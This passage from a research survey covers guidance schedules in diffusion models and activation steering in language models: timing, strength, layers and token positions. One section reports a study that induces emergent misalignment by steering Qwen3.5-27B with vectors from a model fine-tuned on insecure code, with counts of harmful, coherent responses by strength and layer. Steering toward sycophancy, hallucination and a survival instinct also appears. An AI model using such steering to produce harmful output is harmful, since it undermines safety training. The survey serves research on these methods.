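If this is right, guidance in the middle stage is useful partly because it does so little harm there. The critical window for a mode falls in that stage, but intervening before then affects the choice of mode most. This fits the earlier finding that a deterministic sampler is easiest to redirect early. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had suggested checking whether a dataset's speciation interval overlaps the interval in which guidance helps.

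The experiments agree with the theory, although most are demonstrations on single prompts. When Jin and colleagues prompted a model for a clean bathroom, strong early guidance produced similar rooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance produced more varied ones. To test the last stage, they started several images from the same noise, added small disturbances midway and compared the results. The mean squared difference between the images was 0.0103 when the guidance weight stayed low throughout and 0.0025 when it rose late.

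A more general account of accumulation comes from Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*. For a deterministic sampler, they prove that guidance changes the probability of an output x from p(x) to something proportional to

p(x) · exp(−½ ∫ g²(s) · (w(s) − 1) · A(s) ds)

Here g²(s) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise at time s, and A(s) depends on how the conditional and unconditional distributions differ along the path that ends at x. The contributions of all the steps add up inside the exponent. Guidance also changes the path, which changes A for the other steps.

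In one standard noise schedule, g² rises from 0.1 to 20, so the coefficient multiplying a constant guidance weight is 200 times larger at the noisiest end than at the cleanest. A also varies, so the coefficient alone doesn't determine the effect of guidance, but it helps explain why a constant weight has such uneven effects across noise levels.

Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points arranged in a circle, four of which the class should produce twice as often as the others. Without distortion, the ratio of the rarest of those four to the most common would be 1. With a constant guidance weight of 9, it was only 0.1. Moving guidance towards lower noise, while keeping the same total, raised it to 0.81.

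### On-off, smooth and learned schedules

Several groups have since tried to improve on the plain interval. Jin and colleagues compared four schedules on a text-to-image model limited to ten network evaluations, including a straight-line rise and fall and a smooth hump that follows a beta curve. They scored images by FID and by ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences, for which higher scores are better.

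| Schedule | FID, w = 3 | FID, w = 9 | ImageReward, w = 3 | ImageReward, w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 28.3 | 39.0 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| On-off interval | 30.5 | 28.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Straight rise and fall | 27.9 | 30.3 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Beta curve | 28.7 | 32.2 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

Constant guidance is fine at low weights but poor at high ones. Whether an interval or a smooth rise and fall works better depends on the metric. At w = 9, the interval has the best FID and the smooth rise and fall has the best ImageReward. These results do not really contradict the finding by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that smooth weighting gave no gain, because that study chose its settings by distance from real images and did not use a preference model.

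Adaptive projected guidance (APG) changes the direction of guidance instead of its timing. It splits the guidance term into a part parallel to the conditional estimate and a part at right angles to it, and weakens the parallel part. At w = 9, APG improved the FID of constant guidance from 39.0 to 35.0. FID stayed at 28.4 when APG was added to interval guidance, and improved only from 30.3 to 29.8 when it was added to the rise-and-fall schedule. In this test, changing the timing improved FID more than APG did and left less for APG to correct.

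An interval can also do worse than constant guidance. Jiang and Ma scaled every schedule to the same total dose of w − 1 and ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for eight evaluations. Their interval, which they did not tune, covered the middle 60% of the timesteps. At a nominal weight of 3 it had a slightly better FID than constant guidance (72.5 against 74.4), but at 7 it was worse (70.8 against 67.7), and at 23 much worse (110.9 against 82.3). Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave the same pattern. To deliver the full dose in 60% of the time, the interval at a nominal weight of 23 has to use an actual weight of 37.7. A narrower interval is therefore not necessarily better, because concentrating the dose helps only if the guidance at each step does not become too strong.

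In the paper's own schedule, derived from the formula above, guidance starts near zero, rises, and then falls back to near zero. This schedule helps mainly at high guidance weights. At a weight of 23, its FID of 74.5 was the best of the four schedules, but at a weight of 3, its FID was the worst.

These runs also used very few steps, and longer steps make strong guidance more damaging. When Jin and colleagues increased the budget from 10 evaluations to 20 at w = 9, constant guidance improved from 39.0 to 29.1, but interval guidance was still better, at 25.4.

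In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) learn a separate guidance weight for each step instead of choosing the schedule's shape by hand. Their objective rewards samples that fit the prompt and penalises the generated distribution for moving away from the original data. They measure both on samples from the guided model, because a change at one noise level alters every later state and cannot be judged in isolation. On four models, samples generated with the learned schedules matched the prompt or class better than those generated with constant or hand-designed schedules at a similar FID.

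In continuous image models, researchers mostly agree that guidance should be weak at the start and stronger in the middle. They differ about the end, where Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found little effect and Jin and colleagues found a loss of fine variety, but neither result supports keeping guidance strong there. *Dual Orthogonal Guidance for Robust Diffusion-based Handwritten Text Generation* (2025) uses a triangular schedule, which raises guidance towards the middle and then lowers it, because strong guidance near the end can leave artefacts in fine pen strokes.

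Limited-interval guidance is now a standard baseline in research on schedules, but constant guidance is still the default. Even *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026), which intervenes at chosen steps for safety, uses a single guidance scale for each model, 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.0 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Guidance in masked diffusion

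A masked diffusion model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over many steps. The share of positions still masked takes the place of the noise level. Guidance changes the token probabilities. If p is a token's probability with the prompt and q is its probability without it, the guided probability is proportional to p^w · q^(1−w).

Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, found that existing versions of this method have a side effect. Guidance changes which token the model writes, as intended, but also how soon it writes it. For a single position and an evenly paced schedule, the chance that the position is still masked when a fraction t of the process remains is

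t^Z, where Z is the sum of p^w · q^(1−w) over all tokens

Without guidance, Z is 1 and half the positions are still masked halfway through. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 given the prompt and 0.5 each without it. With a guidance weight of w = 3, Z is 2.08 and only 24% of positions are still masked at the halfway point, so the model fills in many tokens while it has little context.

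The correction divides out Z, so guidance affects only the choice of token. It improved images on ImageNet, and it raised the accuracy of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion language model, on MATH-500 at every guidance strength tested. Some of the harm that seems to come from guiding too early may therefore come from a flaw in how earlier methods applied guidance.

Timing still mattered after the correction. In an exact analysis of two tokens, Rojas and colleagues found that when the model fills the tokens at different times, the result mostly resembles the distribution for the later guidance weight. They therefore recommend weak guidance at the start and strong guidance in the middle and at the end. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, FID improved when guidance rose during generation and worsened when it fell. A gradual ramp reached a lower FID than an abrupt switch. However, their formulas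 let the guidance weight w drop to 0, which means ignoring the class completely, whereas an ordinary guidance interval drops it to 1. If their code follows the formulas, the falling schedules finish with no class information, which could by itself worsen FID.

For text, *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys gave LLaDA-Instruct 13 kinds of task with checkable requirements, such as including certain keywords, keeping to a length or expressing a sentiment, with 200 prompts for each. The model wrote 64 tokens in 64 steps, with guidance equivalent to w = 3 in the formula above. They tested switching guidance off at seven different points between 5% and 60% of the way through, and looked for the earliest point after which the drop in success rate stayed within a small tolerance.

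For prompts with such a point, it typically came between 16% and 42% of the way through generation, depending on the task. At the median switch, 70% of the tokens were still masked in the keyword tasks, 78% in the length task and 55% in the sentiment task. Compared with full guidance, switching guidance off at each prompt's own point lowered success by less than 3 percentage points, if at all, on all 13 tasks. On sentiment it raised success from 66.6% to 70.8%, so late guidance was harmful there.

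The result for all 13 tasks is weaker than it sounds because many prompts had no safe switching point in the tested range and kept guidance to the end. This happened for 46% of sentiment prompts and 49% of prompts in one keyword task. In another task it happened for every prompt, so the comparison could not have shown a difference. Within a task, some prompts met the requirement without guidance, and some did worse with it. Choosing a switching point for each prompt beat the best single cut-off by 9.5 to 13.4 points on keywords, length and sentiment.

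Zhou and colleagues explain the early benefit with a formula for a single step. For a small weight, guidance changes the chance of success by about

w · Cov(δ, q)

where δ is how strongly guidance favours a possible next state, q is the chance that the model would succeed from that state without further guidance, and the covariance runs over the possible next states. Once the outcome has settled, q is the same for all of them and the covariance is zero. If guidance favours states with a lower chance of success, the covariance is negative and guidance does harm.

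The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Rojas and colleagues tested their schedules only on images and measured the distribution of the results. Zhou and colleagues tested text and measured whether it met a requirement, which may be determined long before the model has written most of the words. They also applied guidance at the start of generation for every text before switching it off, so they did not find out whether the first few steps needed it. A schedule with early guidance could meet the requirement and still reduce variety, and neither study measured both on the same task.

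### Negative prompts

A negative prompt names something to keep out of an image. Its estimate replaces the unconditional one in the guidance formula, so each step moves the image away from what the prompt names. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied when negative prompts take effect, using Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps.

In one study, negative prompts took effect later than positive ones. When "glasses" was in the positive prompt, the model's attention for that word settled on the face of the woman in the image within four steps. When the word was in the negative prompt, its attention did not reach the face until the eighth step. The two prompts influence each other only through the shared image, so the negative prompt has nothing to act on until the face has begun to form. Across ten pairs of prompts, the relative strength of the negative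 prompt peaked around step 5 for objects and levelled off around step 10 for adjectives.

Applying a negative prompt too early can produce the object it is meant to exclude. In one example, an image generated without a negative prompt had no glasses, but glasses appeared when "glasses" was used as a negative prompt for only the first three steps. Ban and colleagues suggest that subtracting an object's pattern from a plain background leaves a faint outline, which the denoiser then tries to complete. Tests on five pairs of prompts support this part of their explanation. Ban and colleagues also argue that the process has momentum, because the noise estimates at consecutive steps are almost identical. This evidence is weaker, because estimates would be similar in any process that changes slowly.

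A negative prompt needed the fewest steps to remove an object when it was introduced in the middle of the process. It needed about four steps when it started at the sixth step, compared with about ten when it started at the first. After step 11, it could not remove the object at all.

Ban and colleagues then limited negative prompts to steps 5–15 and tested them on 1,000 text prompts from each of six datasets. GPT-4V judged that the object was gone in 54% of cases, compared with 63% when the negative prompt was on throughout. (The caption of the results table reverses the two columns, but the ratio printed beside them fits only this order.) In 83% of comparisons, it judged the image from the limited version to be closer to the original.

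An unwanted object may appear early in generation, late or not at all, so a fixed range of steps for guidance can't suit every image. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) instead varies the guidance strength with the estimated probability that the forbidden content is present, so guidance fades to nothing when the negative prompt is irrelevant. But *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) points out that this strength follows the odds, which grow very quickly as the probability approaches 1. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 takes the odds from 9 to 99, so a small error in the estimate becomes a large error in strength.

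There is little other evidence to check these findings against. *VSF* (2025) counted only three earlier studies of negative guidance that changes during generation, including the two above.

### Safety guidance and other edits

Safety guidance uses similar methods to keep violent or sexual content out of images. Starting it earlier gives more control over what an image contains but also changes harmless images more.

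At high noise, the denoiser's estimate of the clean image lacks fine detail but already shows the overall layout. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* uses these estimates to detect unsafe content early and steer away from it. *SP-Guard* (2025) estimates how risky the prompt is in the first few steps, then applies guidance at full strength to the parts of the image that seem unsafe, and reduces it later to protect image quality.

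*Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025), which shifts the text representation in a safe direction, recommends starting later, at step 15 of a 50-step run. The main structure is in place by then, so a harmless prompt such as "an apple" is unaffected. According to the paper, guidance no longer works after two thirds of the steps. The recommendation is based on the researchers' own observations, and the best starting point presumably depends on what makes the image unsafe. If the problem is the arrangement of the scene, waiting until the structure has settled may be too late.

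*Active Learning Inspired ControlNet Guidance for Augmenting Semantic Segmentation Datasets* (2025) found that early guidance altered the structure of objects and late guidance mainly their texture, as in the earlier experiments on moving objects and changing styles. Early guidance could also be stronger before the changes looked unnatural. This is compatible with the harm that strong early CFG does, because one test measured whether each image looked natural and the other whether many images were too alike.

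In a case study of diffusion transformers, *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that interventions at later timesteps had stronger safety effects. This conflicts with the findings that late edits arrive after the content has settled, but the evidence is not strong enough to overturn them. Images often became safer at later timesteps even without the intervention, and the paper gives the best setting only as "50 steps", which could mean the length of the run rather than the timing of the edit.

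## How do the layer and the strength of steering determine its effect?

The effect of a given steering strength in a language model depends on the layer, much as the same guidance weight in a diffusion model has very different effects at different noise levels. A coefficient that barely changes the output at one layer may ruin it at another, so a reported strength means little unless the layer is also reported.

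### Strength relative to the activation

The norm, or length, of residual stream activations varies with depth and between model families. A steering vector of norm 10 is half as long as an activation of norm 20 but only a tenth as long as one of norm 100. This ratio matters more than the vector's own norm because, in a typical transformer, each attention or MLP component first rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, adding it turns the shorter activation by about 27 degrees and the longer one by about 6.

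Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, therefore scale the push by the norm of the activation they are steering:

h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one, and ‖h‖ is the activation's current norm at that token. A strength of 0.1 therefore adds a vector a tenth as long as the activation, whatever the layer or model. They tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Zhu and Zhu's scale uses the average norm at the layer instead, which gives tokens with short activations a proportionally larger push.

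Many studies leave the difference-of-means vector at its natural length. The strength then counts multiples of the gap between the positive and negative examples. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use a measure of where an activation lies along that gap:

κ = 2(h − μ)·v / ‖v‖²

where μ is the midpoint between the two means. The negative mean is at −1 and the positive mean at +1. Adding αv raises κ by 2α, so a strength of 1 carries an activation from the negative mean to the positive one. A strength of 5 carries it to +9, nine times as far from the midpoint as the average positive example.

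It helps to know the strength on both the gap scale and the relative scale. If the gap has length 10 and the activation has length 100, a strength of 5 on the gap scale gives a push of length 50, which is 0.5 on the relative scale. This push is only half as long as the activation, but it goes far beyond the typical example of the behaviour.

### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how the output should change as steering strength rises. Their proofs concern a simplified model whose vocabulary is divided into equally sized concepts that share no tokens. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other. The model has no layers. It gives each context a vector h and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for every token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.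 The proofs also assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

Steering changes the logits from Wh to Wh + αWv, so each token's logit moves in a straight line as α grows. Apart from a constant that cancels in the softmax, the slope for token z is

M(z) = (mean log-probability of z over P) − (mean log-probability of z over N)

where P and N are the positive and negative contexts. The steered probability is therefore proportional to

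p(z) · exp(αM(z))

Guidance in masked diffusion has the same form, with w − 1 in place of α and log(p/q) in place of M. Both interventions multiply each token's odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the dose.

As the steering strength α increases, a token's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its own slope minus the probability-weighted average slope of all tokens. This average rises with α because steering moves probability towards tokens with higher slopes. Most tokens therefore become more likely until the average exceeds their own slope, and then become less likely. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest slope, whose probability always rises, and those with the lowest, whose probability always falls.

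Suppose a model is completing the sentence "I feel", and only three words are possible: "ecstatic", "pleased" and "fine". Their starting logits are 0, 2 and 3, and steering towards joy gives them slopes of 2, 1 and 0.

| Strength | "ecstatic" | "pleased" | "fine" | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
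| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 3.46 |

The probability of "pleased" peaks at 0.45, at a strength of 1.5, where the average slope reaches 1. Beyond that strength, "pleased" loses probability to "ecstatic" faster than it gains it from "fine". The combined probability of the two joyful words never falls. It follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, from 0.05 at a strength of −2 to 0.29 at 0, 0.84 at 2 and 0.99 at 4. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept follows such a curve in general, up to a stretching of the strength axis, and that tokens outside the concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. There should therefore be a range of strengths at which the concept is prominent but the model still has several words to choose from.

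For cross-entropy, the theorem covers strengths near zero:

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

Var(M) is the variance of the slopes under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so any small change in either direction raises it. In the example, raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in "pleased", from 0.018 to 0.035, but quadruples the increase in cross-entropy, from 0.0015 to 0.0061. The first small amount of steering therefore raises cross-entropy only slightly, and each further equal step raises it by more than the last.

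This stops being a good guide at high strengths. In the simplified model the cost eventually grows in proportion to α, without limit. In a real transformer it levels off, because the model normalises the residual stream before computing the logits. Imagine a final activation of norm 100 and a steering contribution at right angles to it. If the contribution has length 100, the two count equally after normalisation. If it has length 10,000, the original activation makes up only 1% of the normalised vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the logits approach

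LN(v)Wᵀ

where LN is the normalisation and W now converts the final activation into logits. The prompt does not appear in this expression. A model under extreme steering gives the same predictions whatever the user asked.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. They added the vector to every token of the prompt, usually at a middle layer.

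The rise and fall of individual tokens appeared across models and concepts. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy and "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. But the researchers plotted only the eight most likely tokens at the highest strength, so the plots do not show how common the pattern is in the whole vocabulary. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the steepest slopes should end up most likely. This held for steering at the final layer but generally not at intermediate ones, presumably because the remaining layers transform the edit before it reaches the logits.

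The prediction about cross-entropy was the best supported. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around zero steering strength and plateaued at high strengths.

The sigmoid was less reliable, and the researchers describe the prediction as "more often true than false". They generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a language model judge whether the concept was present. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token, and the concept disappeared for a range of strengths. In another case, steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced an early spike in the curve because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt removed most of the spike. Under the original prompt, the judge was told to accept any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a high score does not mean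 that the text was usable.

### What happens to the text as strength rises

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can reproduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, averaged the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompts, and added the resulting vectors to the original model. They then gave the steered model 313 harmful requests and had a judge rate each response for harm and coherence.

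With steering at layers 0 to 15, all 313 responses were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were coherent at strength 3, and 4 at strength 5. At strength 5, the output was often nearly empty or consisted of formatting markers.

The number of responses that were both harmful and coherent rose from 1 at a steering strength of 1 to 27 at 2 and 117 at 2.5, then fell to 40 at 3 and 0 at 5. At a strength of 5 the model had almost stopped producing sentences, so the count of 0 doesn't show that it had become safe again. At a strength of 3, 63% of the responses that were still coherent were harmful.

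The peak is also narrow. Testing only strengths of 1, 3 and 5 would have given a maximum of 13% and missed the 37% at 2.5.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found a similar pattern in a more ordinary task. They steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries written by thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They left the vectors at their natural length and used strengths from −5 to 5. For Llama 1B, a strength of 1 raised the average sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.20, and 2 raised it to 0.79.

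Quality fell substantially in all the models once the strength went above 2 in either direction. At first the summaries remained readable but contained invented facts that fit the steering, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths they broke down into repeated words associated with the vector. The invented facts are arguably more dangerous than the repetition, because a fluency check would not detect them.

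The effect of steering strength also depended on the behaviour. In Llama 8B, the summaries' similarity to the reference summaries stayed stable under sentiment steering between −1.5 and 1.5, but toxicity steering reduced it at strengths above 1. Toxic text did not appear until a strength of about 2, when the writing had already deteriorated badly. Safety training may explain this, although the study did not compare the models with versions that lacked it.

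Larger models tolerated strong steering better. Prompting for the same property reduced the steering strength required. Gemma 12B reached a sentiment score of about 0.5 at a strength of 0.5 with such a prompt, but needed a strength of 1.5 with steering alone. At a given strength, combining the two did more damage than steering alone, so the advantage is that a lower strength is enough.

### Steering several layers at once

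Steering more layers multiplies the dose because the residual stream accumulates what each layer adds. Suppose an activation has norm 100 and a program adds the same vector, of length 5, at each of 16 layers. Each addition is only 5% of the activation's norm, but if the layers don't remove them, they add up to a vector of length 80. Sixteen vectors of length 5 at right angles to each other would add up to a length of only 20.

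Vectors from neighbouring layers are likely to overlap. If fine-tuning changes the activations at layer 3, the residual stream carries most of that change forward to layer 4. The difference vectors for both layers then include it, so adding both vectors applies it twice. This may help explain why Qwen3.5-27B collapsed when Cao and colleagues steered its first 16 layers at a strength of 3. That edit produced only 63 coherent responses, harmful or not, while steering only layers 22 to 25 at the same strength produced 105 that were both harmful and coherent. The two settings differ in both the number and the position of the steered layers, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of each.

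The same problem affects their comparison of layers:

| Layers steered | Number of layers | Harmful and coherent responses (of 313) |
|---|---|---|
| 19–23 | 5 | 32 |
| 21–24 | 4 | 45 |
| 22–25 | 4 | 105 |
| 24–25 | 2 | 1 |

Cao and colleagues conclude from the last row that higher layers do not induce misalignment. But that edit also used half as many layers as the best one, so the dose may have been too low. The fairest comparison is between the two groups of four layers, where moving up by one layer more than doubled the count. Even in that comparison, a low count could mean either that the steering was too weak or that it made the text incoherent. The results also vary between experiments. Steering layers 22 to 25 at a strength of 3 gave 23% in the main test and 34% in this one.

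Steering more layers does not always give more control. *First-Order Steering* (2026) computes vectors for all layers together, which avoids the degraded output that steering every layer can cause. This gave more control than steering one layer in some models but not in others.

Steering sometimes has to cover several layers to change a model's behaviour. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered with the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. An edit at one layer showed up there but disappeared within a few layers and did not change the model's behaviour. Steering a range of layers made the effect last through to the output. Later layers may not use a direction that is good for reading a property, so the weakness of single-layer steering may be specific to probe weights.

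### Early, middle and late layers

Researchers usually steer near the middle of the network. One explanation is that the early layers are still interpreting the input tokens and the last ones are preparing the next token. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which scores training examples by their relevance to a concept, found that the scores were concentrated in the middle layers. It hypothesizes that stronger steering there would disrupt the model less, but leaves this to future work.

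When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered early layers, the probabilities of individual tokens still rose and fell with steering strength, but the tokens that came to dominate were less often related to the concept than when they steered middle or late layers. However, very late edits leave the model few layers in which to use the new information, so they act more like a direct adjustment to the token scores.

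The best layer also depends on where the relevant information is. *Line of Sight* (2025) steered a model that takes both images and text by adding vectors at the image tokens, and found that this worked better at earlier layers. That result alone would not be convincing, because the edits were the same size at every layer, and if activations grow with depth, the relative dose shrinks. But *Line of Sight* also erased the image tokens' activations at different layers. Erasing them early was catastrophic, while erasing them after layer 12 had a negligible effect on the coherence of the output. By then the necessary information had apparently already moved from the image tokens to the text tokens, so editing the image tokens was too late, as it is after a critical window in image generation.

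### Does the best layer transfer?

The best layer often differs between behaviours, even in the same model. Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each combination they tried 22 layers and five strengths, making 110 settings. They then asked whether a cheap calculation could replace most of this search. Their measure, d′, shows how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector:

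d′ = (gap between the two means) / (typical spread within each set)

The gap is always 2 on the κ scale, so d′ is about 3.1 if the typical spread is 0.65. The calculation uses activations the experimenter already collected to build the vector, so it needs no extra model runs.

Hundia and colleagues tested two choices of layer, the one with the highest d′ and the best of the three with the highest d′. They compared each with the best layer from the full search. The table shows the median share of the best layer's improvement that each choice recovered.

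| Test and source of the steering vector | Highest d′ | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Trying the top three layers at five strengths takes 15 settings instead of 110. Some failures don't show in the medians, however. With vectors from the last token before the response, steering Llama at the layer with the highest d′ raised the hallucination score from 0.28 to 0.44, while the best layer reached 0.97. Steering Qwen towards a survival instinct had little effect at any layer when the vector came from the average over the response. The test sets were small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 free-text prompts for each behaviour, and the search left out the first ten layers.

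Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, reached a similar conclusion with 20 concepts and three models, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B. They ranked layers by how consistently the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in the same direction just before the model began its reply. An automatic search over layers and strengths needed 13.7 trials on average to reach 95% of its best score. Limiting the search to the 15 highest-ranked layers cut this to 8.2 and hardly changed the best score, but it noticeably hurt steering for 8 of the 60 model-concept pairs, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case.

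Steering worked well for some concepts over a wide range of layers and strengths, but for others a small change from the best layer or strength sharply reduced the effect. These difficult concepts tended to be those whose direction changed from one question to another, so the average vector fitted none of the questions well. Robertson and colleagues argue that testing at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when the problem is a poorly chosen setting.

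Their scoring is rather generous, though, because it takes the ordinary average of the concept and coherence scores. A perfectly coherent reply with no trace of the concept gets 50 out of 100. The harmonic mean used in AxBench would give it 0.

Using one fixed layer per model can still be a reasonable default for many behaviours. Xenos and colleagues used layer 15 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whatever the concept. Their method beat six other steering methods on all four groups of tasks in each model. These results don't show how much searching for the best layer for each behaviour would have improved performance.

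Matching layers by relative depth helps when moving between models, but it gives only a starting point for the search.

### Do later layers compensate for an edit?

Later layers sometimes undo part of an intervention. Researchers first studied this self-repair by removing components from a model, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises the earlier findings. In the language model Chinchilla 7B, some layers compensated for the removal of others, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to normalisation and part to a small number of neurons. The 2026 paper also treats removal as a dose that varies in size, since setting an activation to zero and setting it to its average value can change it by quite different amounts.

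*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) shows that later layers can compensate for a change made in an earlier one. The paper studies text diffusion models, whose activations contain information about how far generation has progressed. Researchers altered this signal at layer 6 and used probes to track it through the later layers. By the final blocks, the probe readings were almost the same as without the edit. When they pushed the signal to an extreme value, however, a difference remained to the end. If other models behave similarly, a weak edit may do nothing and a stronger one may have a sudden effect, because the later layers can compensate only for limited changes.

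An edit can also fade without later layers correcting it. Suppose a vector of norm 50 is added to an activation of norm 100, and the activation's norm grows to 400 by the last layer. The vector is still there in full, but its norm is now an eighth of the activation's instead of half. To show that later layers compensate for an edit, an experiment has to find a response in them that opposes it.

In other cases, steering works only if the vector persists through most of the network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an experiment that added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers in between had computed from it. In all 14 cases, the steering effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. The earliest blocks where much of the effect survived subtraction were 22–24 in Qwen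 and 18–25 in Llama. The model therefore took many layers to turn the edit into a change that could last without the vector.

These results are compatible because they involve different models and directions. They mean that a vector may have its main effect at a different layer from the one where it is added.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found clearer cases of Llama-3.3-70B recovering in its written answer when steered at layer 33, about 41% of the way through the model, than at layer 50. The paper suggests a possible reason, which is that later layers correct edits, so an earlier edit leaves more opportunity for correction. The researchers chose layer 33 partly because it gave these results, so the comparison is weak evidence for that explanation.

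Compensation might also make some overshooting harmless. *MoRFI* (2026) steered fine-tuned models to recover knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the strengths that worked best moved activations 1.9 to 3.9 times as far as fine-tuning had on average. Recovery did not seem to suffer, which is consistent with later layers correcting the excess, but the paper did not measure that correction directly.

### Choosing a strength

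Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding an upper limit by raising the strength until the output clearly degenerates, either because a few tokens receive nearly all the probability or because the answers no longer depend on the prompt. They then suggest searching below that limit for the strength that produces the most of the target concept without exceeding a set loss of quality, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

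The quadratic law can save some work in the second step. If a strength of 0.1 raises cross-entropy by 0.002, a strength of α raises it by roughly 0.2α², so a maximum acceptable increase of 0.05 allows a strength of about 0.5. An experimenter would still have to test that value, because the law holds only for strengths near zero.

The procedure has to be repeated for each candidate layer. Hundia and colleagues used a practical version of it for free text. They rejected any combination of layer and strength unless more than 28 of 32 responses were at least fairly fluent, then picked the strength with the highest behaviour score. Without this filter, a judge might count nonsense as successful steering towards hallucination.

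The theory does not predict the upper limit or determine how much loss of quality is acceptable. A cross-entropy budget can also miss the invented facts that Braun and colleagues found, since those appeared in fluent summaries and cross-entropy on ordinary web text does not measure whether a summary is true. Someone steering a summariser would need to set a limit on factual errors as well.

The best strength may differ between prompts, even for one behaviour at one layer. In the three-word example, the probability of "pleased" peaks at a strength of 1.5. If a different prompt gave "fine" a starting logit of 6 instead of 3, the peak would move to a strength of 3. At that strength, the first prompt would produce "ecstatic" 71% of the time. A fixed strength is therefore a compromise between prompts, and tests on only a few prompts can easily overestimate how well it will work on others.

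## Which tokens should be steered, and for how long?

After choosing a layer and a strength, an experimenter still has to decide which tokens receive the steering vector. It can be applied to the whole prompt, the prompt's last token, the first few words of the reply, or every token until the model stops. Many common methods steer every generated token. Several recent studies suggest that this is often more steering than the behaviour requires, and that the excess causes much of the damage.

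### Steering the prompt or the reply

How strongly a model can be steered before its output breaks down depends on which token positions are steered. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, increased the strength of difference-of-means vectors at four sets of positions. The table shows the approximate strength at which most outputs became nonsense.

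| Tokens steered | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

The number of steered tokens doesn't explain this pattern, because steering up to 32 output tokens was no worse than steering one prompt token. Steering the whole prompt was far more destructive, plausibly because it leaves the model no intact version of the question, while steering the output doesn't change the question. However, the replies were limited to 32 tokens, so damage from steering the output had little time to build up.

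Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, also measured text quality. They trained each vector and its strength together instead of taking a difference of means. The task was to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. The table gives AxBench scores from 0 to 2 for ten concepts per model, with the overall score before the slash and the concept score alone after it.

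| Tokens steered | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
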